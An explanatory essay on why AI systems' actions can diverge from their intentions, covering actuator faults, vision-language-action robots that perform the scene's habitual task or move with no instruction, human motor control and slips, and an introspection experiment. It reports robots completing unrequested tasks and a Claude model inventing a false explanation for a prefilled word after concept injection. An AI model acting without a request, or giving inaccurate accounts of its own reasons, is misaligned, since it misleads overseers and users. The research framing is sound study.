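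On present evidence, competition is the better explanation of answer thrashing. It requires only a calculation and a memorised answer, and the transcript contains direct evidence of both. The other explanation also requires a controller that failed to suppress 48, and nobody has found one. Under either explanation, the link between reasoning and action is weak, because a correct calculation did not determine the final answer.

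The seahorse loop involves no such competition. GPT-5 acts consistently on a false belief, and each correction follows sensibly from the emoji it has just read. Correcting that belief removes the problem. For answer thrashing, the main fix is to correct the wrong label, which the thrashing could help engineers find. When a model repeatedly derives one answer but is rewarded for another, engineers have good reason to check which is right.

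## When a robot's movements do not carry out the command

A token appears in the text exactly as the language model output it, but a robot's motors, gears and joints can make its movement differ from the command. The movement can also be wrong because the motors correctly carried out a command from the robot's policy that didn't match what the owner said. If the household robot drives past the blue cup, either could be the cause.

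### Faults in the actuator

One formula covers most of the common faults:

executed = limit(*L* × commanded + *d*)

*L* is the actuator's effectiveness, *d* is a bias that acts regardless of the command, and "limit" cuts off anything beyond the actuator's range. A healthy actuator has *L* = 1 and *d* = 0.

In a *partial loss* of effectiveness, *L* is between 0 and 1, as when a weak battery turns the wheels at half the commanded speed. When an actuator *sticks*, *L* = 0 and *d* is the speed or position at which it stuck. *Saturation* occurs when a command exceeds the actuator's limit, so if the command is 2 metres per second and the wheels can reach only 0.5, the robot moves at 0.5. If someone has wired the steering backwards, *L* is negative. *Delay* requires a change to the formula, because the executed action then depends on an earlier command.

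Feedback corrects some of these faults and makes others worse. Suppose the robot is following a straight line down a hallway and is *x* metres to the left of it. Its executed action is its sideways speed, so *x*′ = executed, where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes. The controller commands −2*x*, which steers the robot back faster the further it has strayed. A dragging wheel also pushes it to the left at *d* = 0.3 metres per second. Leaving the limit aside:

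*x*′ = −2*Lx* + 0.3

The robot can stop drifting only where the right-hand side is zero, at *x* = 0.15 / *L*. With *L* = 1, it settles 0.15 metres from the line. With *L* = 0.5, it settles 0.3 metres away, because the weakened correction cancels the drag only at twice the distance.

With *L* = −0.5, the equation becomes *x*′ = *x* + 0.3. The further left the robot is, the faster it moves left, so the feedback amplifies the error it was meant to remove, and the error grows without bound. In a wide enough hallway, a robot starting on the line would be 0.5 metres away after one second and 5.7 metres after three. If the steering had stopped working (*L* = 0), the robot would have drifted only 0.9 metres in three seconds.

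Delay can have a similar effect even when *L* = 1. A robot that corrects for where it was a moment ago overshoots the line. With this controller, each overshoot is larger than the last if the delay exceeds π/4 seconds (about 0.79 seconds).

USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. In its 1999 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the plane probably crashed because its rudder moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command, after a valve in the hydraulic unit that drives the rudder jammed. When the valve jams this way, pressing the pedal to correct a turn makes the turn worse. The rudder moved as far as the airflow allowed, so it had reached its limit in the formula.

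### How engineers compensate

The usual remedy for a steady bias is *integral action*, in which the controller also adds up the past error and commands more correction the longer the error lasts. In the hallway, this brings the robot back to the line when *L* is 1 or 0.5, but makes the error worse when *L* is negative. During saturation, the sum keeps growing while the motor can do no more, which can make the robot overshoot. Engineers prevent this by freezing the sum when the actuator reaches its limit.

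For larger faults, the controller needs to detect what has gone wrong. It can predict the movement each command should produce, compare the prediction with a sensor reading, and estimate *L* and *d* from the difference. Suppose a command of 0 produces a speed of 0.3 and a command of 1 produces −0.2. Then *d* = 0.3 and *L* = −0.5. To get the speed it wants, the controller can now send

commanded = (desired − *d*) / *L*

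To get a speed of −1, the robot sends a command of 2.6, which the faulty steering turns into −1. The method needs a sensor that measures the executed action correctly, and enough time to estimate the fault before the robot hits something.

Commands have no effect on an actuator with *L* = 0, so engineers add spare actuators. Aircraft have several control surfaces and hydraulic systems, and a controller can shift the work to those that still function. Engineers also remove known faults from the design, as Boeing did when it developed a new rudder control system for the 737 after the accidents of the 1990s. A learned policy may come to compensate for faults during training, although Langlois and Everitt showed that this depends on the algorithm and on which action is recorded during training.

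All these methods are meant to make the robot's action match the command, and they assume the command was right. That assumption is much less reliable when a neural network chooses the command.

### From an instruction to a movement

Traditional robots use separate programs to recognise objects, plan movements and control motors. A *vision-language-action model* combines much of this in one system that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025) that these models build on networks already trained to connect images with text, and that they need large collections of robot recordings. One collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools recordings from 22 different robots and covers 527 skills.

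Some of these models generate movements as tokens, much as a language model generates words. Two widely studied ones, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, work differently. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) describe their two main parts in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* A large *backbone* turns the images and the instruction into internal activations. A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses these activations to produce a short series of movements called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process.

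The action expert learns through *flow matching*. During training, the program takes a movement *x*₁ from a recorded demonstration, draws random noise *x*₀, and mixes them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · *x*₀ + *t* · *x*₁

The network receives the mixture and must predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. For example, if the noise is 0.9 and the demonstrated movement of a joint is 0.1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −0.8. In use, the action expert starts from fresh noise and adjusts it step by step in the predicted direction until it reaches a movement. The same image and instruction can therefore lead to slightly different movements each time.

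Neither model has a separate part that matches the words of the instruction to objects in the picture. The backbone has to do this implicitly, and the action expert has to use the result. By default, GR00T's action expert reads the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer. If the household robot ran on such a model, no written plan would show whether it intended to fetch the cup or the jar, so researchers would have to find the intention in its activations or infer it from its movements.

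### The right object, but a failed task

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, inferred a model's intention from the robot's movements. Their test, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm must put one object on another. Some tasks use objects missing from the data on which the researchers trained or fine-tuned the models. Others reword the instruction, add distracting objects, or require common sense, such as knowing that a rabbit's favourite vegetable is a carrot. Each model attempted every task from 24 starting arrangements, with three random seeds for each.

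The researchers scored the intention as correct if the gripper came, at any point in the attempt, within a small radius of the object it should pick up. They recorded separately whether the robot grasped that object and whether it completed the task. The table gives averages over the whole test. "Bridge" is BridgeData V2, a large set of robot recordings. All the models except the two Octo models are built on a vision-language model.

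| Model | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, robot data from Bridge only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, fine-tuned on Bridge | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

In their summary, Fang and colleagues say that most models built on vision-language models have intention scores of 80–100% in every category, and conclude that these models form the right intention but often can't carry it out. Their detailed results include large exceptions. SpatialVLA's score fell to 17.7% when both objects were new to it. When the task required common sense and the scene also contained distracting objects, all four of these models scored between 39% and 56%.

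Under any interpretation, some attempts failed after the robot had reached the right object. The first π0 model in the table reached the right object in almost 90% of attempts but grasped it in only two-thirds. Unfamiliar objects don't fully explain this, because the models generally grasped a Coke can, which was missing from the Bridge data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it. The grasping rate also sometimes changed by up to 40 percentage points when the only difference was the object on which the robot had to put the carrot or Coke can, although the grasp should have been the same. These models evidently don't have a separate grasping skill that works equally well whatever comes next.

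It is less certain that the robots had the right intention. A gripper can pass near the right object on its way to another, and a single frame of this is enough to score. The score also covers only the object to be picked up. If a robot heads for the carrot but means to put it on the wrong plate, it still counts as having the right intention, and its failure looks like poor execution.

More importantly, many of the scenes contained only the two objects that the task required. A policy that had learned to reach for whatever looks easiest to pick up could score well in these scenes without using the instruction. The scenes with distracting objects are a better test, and three of the models still scored 83–85% there. Even so, a robot might approach the carrot because carrots were common in its training. To find out whether the instruction caused the movement, an experimenter has to change only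 the instruction.

### When the scene decides instead of the instruction

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated scenes that each contain several objects. In training, each scene had always been paired with the same task. In the test, they asked for a different object in the same scene, one that the robot could see and reach and had learned to handle in other scenes.

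Depending on the model, the robots made a committed approach to the old object in 86.5–98.3% of attempts, and to the object in the new instruction in only 0.5–13.0%. Physical robots behaved similarly. With GR00T N1.7, they approached the old object 94.2% of the time and completed the old task 90.8% of the time. The robots moved skilfully, so poor motor control can't explain the failure. The same movements would have earned a nearly perfect intention score if the experimenters had given only the usual instruction.

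The instruction still had some effect. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Probes could also identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, where the object's name had just entered the network, so this result shows that the network had kept the name, not that it had formed an intention to fetch the object.

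Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the movements. For π0.5, the instruction contributed 26–28% in the LIBERO simulations and about 10% on the physical robot. Fine-tuning on robot data had made the activations depend more on the scene and less on the requested object. The researchers don't claim that either finding identifies the cause of the failure.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people record demonstrations. An operator usually sets up a scene and performs the same task in it many times, so a scene with a cabinet always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. They express this with an inequality:

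*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

*H*(ℓ | *v*) is how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the scene *v* is known. *I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) is how much the instruction and the action *a* reveal about each other beyond what the scene already reveals. If every scene has only one instruction, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is zero, so *I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) must be zero too. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same kitchen, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy needs the words to choose correctly. The inequality describes only the training data. A model trained with one instruction per scene might still follow a new instruction because of what it learned earlier from images and text, but training on the robot data does not reward it for doing so.

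To see how far a policy could get without words, Lian and colleagues trained one on images alone. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulation, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received the instruction. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO:

| Part of LIBERO | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
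| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three parts, each scene has one task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, almost exactly the rate the policy without language achieved. These comparisons show that a high score doesn't require language, but not that the model with access to the instruction ignored it, because the two models were trained separately.

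Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested which parts of an instruction π0.5 follows. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO layouts and tried each 20 times. The model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and zero across 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object. INT-ACT's intention score doesn't cover this placement step. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model never redirected its movement to the new place. But a success rate alone can't distinguish a robot that ignored the new destination from one that tried to reach it and failed, so Jiang's record of where the robots went is stronger evidence.

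### A written plan with no effect on the arm

Some robots have an explicit plan, which makes it easier to test whether the plan affects what the robot does. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* so that a planner first generated a series of *waypoints*. Each specified where the arm should go, whether the gripper should be open, and how many control steps the movement should take. An action expert then produced the movements between waypoints.

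The researchers erased the planned destinations by replacing each with the arm's current position. In 500 attempts at long tasks, the success rate did not fall. They also measured how much changes to the inputs and plan altered the arm's movements, as a percentage of the change caused by drawing fresh noise for the action expert. The figure was 0.6% for erasing the destinations, 19% for adding four steps to the planned duration, 158% for swapping the instruction, and 281% for swapping the main camera image.

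The action expert received the images and the instruction directly, so it could do the task without the planned destination. Similarly, a household robot that can still see the cup when it reaches the door doesn't need its note. Someone who used the waypoints to predict where the arm was going would often have been right, but only because the planner and the action expert had produced the same destination from the same images.

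The plan also took too long to write. On a physical robot with two arms, each request took 1.27 seconds on average and produced about half a second of movement, so the arms spent 71% of the time standing still, waiting for the next plan. Waiting avoids the growing overshoots of the delayed controller in the hallway, but the robot cannot respond to anything that happens in the meantime.

### Movement without an instruction

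If a robot's task can be determined by the scene, the robot may start work without being asked. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained models an empty instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, 200 times each. All six moved in every attempt. Five completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5–94.0% of attempts, π0.5 most often. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of its 200 attempts.

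When the instruction was empty, π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's own version of GR00T N1.7 most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The same tasks were most common when the instruction was "Do something" or "xxx". The standard score would have missed most of this behaviour, because it checks only for the one task that the experimenters associate with each starting arrangement. Without an instruction, one version of GR00T completed that task in 6.5% of attempts but completed some task in 63%.

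Two versions of GR00T also moved every time they were told to do something impossible, such as eat the cream cheese or paint the cabinet red. One completed an unrelated task in 61% of attempts and the other in 73%. Wulff and Cangelosi found a similar pattern inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T. Naming an object absent from the scene had comparatively little effect on them, while an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right", had a strong effect. The researchers' method measures whether language influences the movement, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

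Jang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training data that contain no examples in which the right action is to wait. Every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

### How far the two diagnoses conflict

Fang and colleagues find that robots can approach the right object and then fail to handle it, while Jiang and colleagues find that they can skillfully handle an object nobody asked for. The same model can have both problems. For example, a robot may head for a carrot because the carrot was always the target in that scene during training, then fumble the grasp because the carrot lies at an awkward angle.

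Fang's team attributes the robot's movement toward the carrot to the understanding that the model inherited from its vision-language backbone, but Jiang's results show that a familiar scene can produce the same movement without that understanding. The most informative comparison is between LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, where each scene had one task, GR00T N1.7 approached the newly requested object in 1.3% of attempts. In LIBERO-Goal, where one kitchen served ten tasks, Jang's team gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task, and they completed it in 92% and 96% of attempts. The two teams used different trained copies, but the model's design was the same, so its training data seem to determine whether it uses the instruction to choose a task.

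Fang's reading is more plausible for INT-ACT than Jiang's results alone would suggest. INT-ACT is built on the SimplerEnv simulation, and its models learned from Bridge, which is more varied than LIBERO-Object. In SimplerEnv, Lian's policy without language succeeded almost 0% of the time, while the comparable model with language reached 55.2%, so the instruction probably affected the model's actions there. When Fang's team reworded the verb, SpatialVLA's score for going to the right object also fell from 100% to 52.1%. The rewording could not have caused that drop if the instruction had no effect on the model's movements.

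On this evidence, a robot is more likely to do the wrong task well in a familiar scene with one usual task, and more likely to attempt the right task and fail among unfamiliar objects. The first case resembles goal misgeneralisation, because in training the robot earned the same score whether it followed the instruction or did the scene's usual task. INT-ACT's intention score doesn't show how many of its successes belong to each case. Adding a second familiar object to each scene and switching the instruction between the two objects would help to show this.

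### Repairs and their gains

Lian's team changed the training objective so that the model gets extra credit for using the instruction. The credit is based on a ratio:

log [π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) / p(*a* | *v*)]

The numerator is the probability of an action given the scene and the instruction, and the denominator is its probability given the scene alone. If the scene alone gives a 0.5 chance of reaching for the eggplant and the instruction raises this to 0.9, the credit is log 1.8, or about 0.59. If the chance is 0.9 with or without the instruction, the credit is zero. The program estimates the credit from how well the model can predict the instruction's words.

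The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa. It requires a change to the network, which accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain in SimplerEnv. A physical arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 before. When the arm had to handle a block whose colour did not appear in training, it still failed in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the original model.

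More varied demonstrations address the cause, but Hou and Zhao found that the benefit shrank quickly as they added tasks. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%. The arm could therefore make the movement, although the researchers attribute this result to memorisation rather than understanding of the instruction. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, its success rate on the new tasks was 28%, and when they included all 40 original tasks, it was only 4%. In the original data, the model could usually choose the right movement from the scene alone, and that data had outweighed the new.

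Fang's team reworded the instructions in the training data, which helped with only part of the problem. A π0 model trained this way approached the right object 98.6% of the time whether or not the test changed the verb, but its task success fell from 56.6% to 45.1% when the verb changed.

Xie's team tried to make the arm depend on its plan. They first fed the planned destination into every layer of the action expert, but success on the long tasks fell to 15%. The arm followed the plan closely but responded much less to what the camera showed, so it no longer corrected its movements. They then blurred the destination with noise during training, sometimes removed it, and blocked this added input during the final stage of producing a movement. Success rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the destination now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. They trained each version only once, and the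 gain on the physical robot was small, from 46 successes in 60 attempts to 51. Separately, they let the planner write a whole waypoint at once, which cut planning time from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds and raised the share of time the arms spent moving from 29% to 66%.

Jang's team tried the simplest fix for robots that start without being asked, which was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. None of the six models ever held still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

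A *gate* outside the model worked better. It has the model generate two action chunks, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction. If the difference between them is small enough to be random noise, the gate treats the instruction as having had no effect and holds the arm still. With five of the models, this stopped the robot in at least 96% of attempts without a real task and wrongly stopped it in at most 5% of attempts with a real task. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions, partly because some of them matched what the model would have done anyway.

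The researchers also trained three copies of GR00T on examples in which the right response was to stay still. None completed a task in 1,800 attempts with an empty or meaningless instruction, but two of the three often failed to keep the arm in place. They kept outputting tiny movements, and an average of just 0.17 millimetres per step can move an arm 5 centimetres over the 300 steps of an attempt. A bias *d* produces this drift when no feedback opposes it. A controller that measured the arm's position could correct the drift, but it would still need a signal for when the arm should stay in place. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three copies started moving every time, and in about two-thirds of those attempts they completed some other task.

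## What human motor control shows about AI agents

The copies of GR00T that engineers trained to stay still let the arm drift, because nothing measured its position and pushed it back. A healthy person can hold an arm in place or pick up a cup with little thought, even though nerves carry signals far more slowly than wires and muscles never respond exactly the same way twice. Researchers in *motor control* study how the brain does this. Their account of how an intention becomes a movement helps identify what AI agents lack, although the comparison fails in several places.

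### How a person reaches for a cup

Suppose a woman wants to pick up a blue cup that stands 30 cm from her hand. Her brain sends commands to her arm muscles, and random errors creep in on the way. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that these errors grow with the size of the command:

force produced = *u* · (1 + *k*ε)

Here *u* is the commanded force, ε is a random number that averages zero and changes from moment to moment, and *k* is the system's noise level. A strong command is therefore less precise than a weak one.

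If one treats the hand as a simple mass and ignores corrections, this implies a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Covering a distance *D* in a time *T* takes forces proportional to *D* / *T*², so halving the time takes four times the force and brings four times the noise. The errors also have less time to push the hand off course, which cancels part of the increase. The spread of the points where the hand ends up is then proportional to

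*k* · *D* / √*T*

When people reach in half the time, the spread in where the hand lands is about 1.4 times as large. Harris and Wolpert's theory is that people choose the movement with the smallest spread in the time they have. For a realistic arm, this predicts that the hand speeds up and slows down smoothly, as it does in real reaches, because a jerky movement would need larger commands, which are noisier.

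The woman also has to correct errors during the reach, but feedback from her senses arrives late. According to *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve*, it reflects the arm's state about 100 milliseconds earlier. A hand moving at 50 cm per second travels 5 cm in that time, so a correction based on its old position could overshoot, as the delayed robot's did in the hallway.

The brain seems to deal with the delay by using a *forward model*, which predicts the result of a command before feedback about it arrives. The prediction is based on a copy of the motor command, called an *efference copy*, and on slightly outdated feedback. Many researchers think the forward model is in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In *A neural network model for development of reaching and pointing*, the prediction is used in place of feedback to choose the next command.

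When feedback does arrive, the brain can compare it with what the forward model predicted for that moment. In 1995, Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan described the comparison with a standard engineering formula:

estimate = predicted + *K* · (sensed − predicted)

*K* = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensory variance)

Suppose the forward model predicts that her hand is 20 cm along its path, with a typical error of 1 cm, and she sees it at 22 cm, with a typical error of 2 cm. Then *K* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the best estimate is 20.4 cm. In dim light the sensory variance would rise, so *K* would fall and she would rely more on the prediction.

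Wolpert and his colleagues tested this by having people move one hand in the dark and then indicate where they thought it was. The participants overestimated how far the hand had gone. The error grew for about the first second of movement and then shrank, as would be expected if people rely mostly on a slightly wrong prediction at first and feedback from the arm gradually corrects it.

A patient, JD, provides more direct evidence for the copied command. She had lost much of her sense of where her limbs were. In *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008) had her reach from a landmark to a target without seeing her hand. She was accurate if she had moved her hand to the landmark herself, but badly off if her hand had been moved there for her. Her position sense was equally poor in both cases, but only the active movement involved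 a command that her brain could copy. This is one patient, but the result is hard to explain without something like a forward model.

Knowing where the hand is still leaves open which errors to correct. Emanuel Todorov and Jordan argued in 2002 that the brain should correct only those that affect the task. Suppose the woman presses on a lid with two fingers and needs a total force of 10 newtons, but the fingers currently supply 6 and 3. In Todorov and Jordan's simplest model, the best change for each finger is

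shortfall / (2 + *c*)

where *c* combines the noise with a penalty for effort. If *c* = 0.5, each finger adds 0.4 newtons and the total rises to 9.8. The model stops slightly short because larger commands would add more noise. It also leaves the fingers unequal, since evening them out would take effort without improving the total. In the same way, her elbow can follow a different path on every reach as long as her hand gets to the cup.

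This theory, called *optimal feedback control*, predicts the straight paths and the smooth rise and fall in speed that researchers observe in reaching, according to *A Real-Time Brain-Machine Interface Combining Motor Target and Trajectory Intent*. Berret, Conessa and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements*, added commands planned in advance, and their model could predict how long reaches take and how much they vary, with or without sight of the hand. Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert (2016), in *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, give a reason why planning matters. How well people can sense a movement may depend on which movement they make, so planning one that keeps the hand easy to see can help.

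People are often unaware of these corrections. In 1998, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked volunteers to draw a straight line to a target while watching a screen that hid their hand. A computer bent the line on the screen by a few degrees. The volunteers steered their hands the other way to compensate, but most reported afterwards that their hands had gone straight ahead. A person can therefore use the difference between prediction and feedback to guide a movement without being able to report the movement accurately.

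### When people do not do what they intend

These mechanisms make the movement match the command, but they can't correct a command that was wrong to begin with. The psychologist Donald Norman, who analysed a large collection of everyday mistakes in 1981, describes someone who meant to put the lid on a sugar bowl but put it on a coffee cup. The hand went where the forward model would have predicted, so comparing that prediction with the senses would have shown no mismatch to correct.

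Norman calls such errors *slips*. He explains that an intention activates several stored action patterns, or *schemas*, and each one runs when the situation matches it well enough. The cup's opening was the same size as the bowl's, so the cup matched. A habit can also take over a less familiar action that starts the same way. One man counting copied pages went from "ten" to "jack, queen, king" because he had recently been playing cards. In Norman's account, competition between patterns can cause slips even when the controller isn't broken, and similar competition best explains answer thrashing.

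Slips are common in healthy people. James Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep diaries for two weeks, and they recorded 433 slips, nearly one per person per day. About 40% were failures of memory, in which people forgot what they had already done or what they had meant to do next. The true number is presumably higher, because people can record only the slips they notice.

Brain damage can weaken the link much more. Some patients with injuries to the frontal lobes, or to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, develop an *anarchic hand*, which makes skilled, purposeful movements against their will. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala describes a woman who was dismayed at dinner when her left hand took leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Patients know that the hand is theirs, and often use the other hand to hold it back.

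One explanation is that seeing an object prompts the movements that usually go with it, and areas near the middle of the frontal lobes normally hold those movements back. When these areas are damaged, the hand acts on whatever is within reach. The robots that Jang's team tested also used whatever was in front of them when their instruction was empty. But the patient intends something else and protests, while nothing in those experiments suggests that the robots intended to stay still. The patients also provide evidence that a controller exists, because unwanted movements occur when it is damaged. Nobody has found an equivalent for answer thrashing.

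A person can also form an intention, keep it in mind for weeks and never act on it. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured this in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). They combined 47 experiments in which researchers persuaded one group of people to intend something, such as exercising more, and compared them with a control group. For both intention and behaviour, they calculated

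*d* = (average of persuaded group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The persuasion changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 but behaviour by only *d* = 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average persuaded person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

This comes close to measuring coupling directly, because the experimenters changed people's intentions and then checked whether their actions changed. The persuasion may also have affected behaviour in other ways, for example by reminding people of the activity, so even the 0.36 may not be due entirely to intention. The effect was smaller for behaviours that people had little control over and for those that easily become habits. These figures cannot be compared with the 0.7% mismatch between Haiku's stated poker decisions and its actions, because Haiku acted immediately after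 stating its decision, while Webb and Sheeran's participants had time to get tired, busy or distracted.

### Getting from concepts to muscles

Even when nothing goes wrong, it is unclear how an intention selects the right motor command, because the two represent the action in different forms. The woman's intention is made of concepts, so she can reason with it and conclude that if the blue cup is behind the kettle, she should move the kettle first. But the motor command must also specify the angle of her wrist and the timing and force of many muscles. Her intention leaves out these details, and she could not put them into words.

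Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia called this the *interface problem* in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014). They hold that the intention and the motor representation each specify an outcome. For the woman to act as she intends, the two outcomes have to match, and not just by luck. But because the intention and the motor representation have different formats, she cannot get from one to the other by ordinary reasoning.

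Their solution is that an intention can point to a motor representation instead of translating it. Its content is something like "do *that*", where "that" picks out whatever action the motor representation specifies. But something still has to ensure that the intention points to the representation for grasping the cup and not the one for knocking it over. That seems to be much the same coordination the proposal was supposed to explain.

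Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie offer another answer in *Intentions and Motor Representations* (2017). They distinguish concepts that only let a person recognise an action from *executable action concepts*, which practice has linked to *motor schemas*. A motor schema is a general pattern for a kind of movement that leaves details such as distance and grip size open. Someone who has only watched pole vaulting has a concept of it, but intending to vault will not produce the right movements. The woman's concept of grasping is linked to a schema, and her view of the cup fills in the details. On this account, the match between intention and movement depends on what she has learned, so it can be missing or incomplete.

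Vision-language-action models pose a similar problem, since training has to connect the words of an instruction to joint movements. The robots in Jiang's experiments reached for the usual object instead of the requested one. Mylopoulos and Pacherie's distinction doesn't fully cover this case, because the robots had the word for the requested object and the skill to handle it. The familiar scene set off a different movement from the one requested, as in Norman's slips.

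A language-model agent has this problem too, even though it writes both its plan and its tool call as text. If it plans to delete the old drafts, it still has to write a command that lists particular files, and the plan doesn't specify which drafts count as old. This gap is easier to examine, though, because the agent can write out how it decided which files were old, whereas the woman cannot explain how she chose the angle of her wrist.

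### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

People recalibrate their movements throughout their lives. If the woman puts on prism glasses that shift her view 10 cm to the right, her first reach will miss the cup by about that much. If each attempt removes a fifth of the remaining error, she will be about 1 cm off after ten attempts. When she takes the glasses off, she misses to the left for a while, so the practice has changed her movements and not just her knowledge of the glasses. *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related* describes such adaptation as calibration of the forward model.

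The weights of most AI agents, by contrast, stay fixed after training. An agent can still adapt through its context. If a calendar tool returns a message that the month must come first, a language model can write dates that way for the rest of the task. But compaction may remove that adjustment, and it is usually lost when the next task begins with an empty context. Engineers can also add a program that keeps estimating a motor's bias and effectiveness, so fixed calibration is a common design choice rather than a necessity.

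Agents may need more calibration than people in some respects and less in others. The woman has had the same arms all her life, and they change slowly. An agent may get a new set of software tools with every task, and robot developers train one policy on recordings from many different machines. But a language model can learn how a tool works from a few sentences of documentation, while reading about prism glasses would not have made the woman's first reach accurate. Software tools also don't become less precise when the command is large, although a mistake in a command to delete a thousand files does far more damage than a mistake in a command to delete one.

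A language model's feedback on its own text is better than any the woman has, because it arrives without noise or significant delay. But this feedback covers only the action the model emitted. To find out what a command did, the agent has to wait for the tool's reply, which may be uninformative or wrong. A robot has a similar gap in feedback while it carries out an action chunk.

Human beings also learn their forward models by acting. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that a language model doesn't do this in its first stage of training. Its predictions never affect what it reads next, so this stage doesn't encourage it to learn the consequences of its own outputs. It can still learn what commands do from written examples, much as someone might learn about pole vaulting by watching. Only later training, on the model's own role in a conversation, encourages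 it to treat its outputs as actions.

*Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* describes how engineers can build a robot that predicts the results of its own commands. One copy of each command goes to the arm, and a second goes to a forward model that calculates how the joints should move. The robot then compares the calculated movement with its sensor readings. In π0.5 and GR00T, neither of the two main parts is designed to predict what the camera should show next.

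The brain also divides the work of controlling movement between areas that can fail separately. Damage can leave a patient's intentions intact while one hand no longer follows them. In a language model, the same weights produce the plan, the tool call and any later check of the call. Sharing weights can help, because what the model learns while planning may carry over to acting. But the check may share the fault it is supposed to find. If the model has misremembered a file's name, both its plan and its command will contain the wrong name, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

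A model can use several mechanisms even though it has one set of weights. Different layers can do different work, and one of them might compare what the model was about to write with what appeared. Claude's protests about the number 48 did not show whether it makes this comparison.

### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

An experiment by Anthropic is the closest test so far of such a comparison. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, a technique called *prefilling*. In the example in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the sentence was about a crooked painting and the prefilled reply was "bread". When Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to give that reply, it usually apologised and called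 the reply an accident.

The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and noticing that bread has nothing to do with paintings. To test whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations at the sentence before the forced reply, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" because it had been thinking of a short story in which the word followed a line about a crooked painting.

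He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and forced words. Within a certain range of layers, inserting the matching concept clearly reduced how often Opus 4.1 denied intending the word. He also inserted unrelated concepts, to control for the effect of disturbing the model at all. Inserting the matching concept later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

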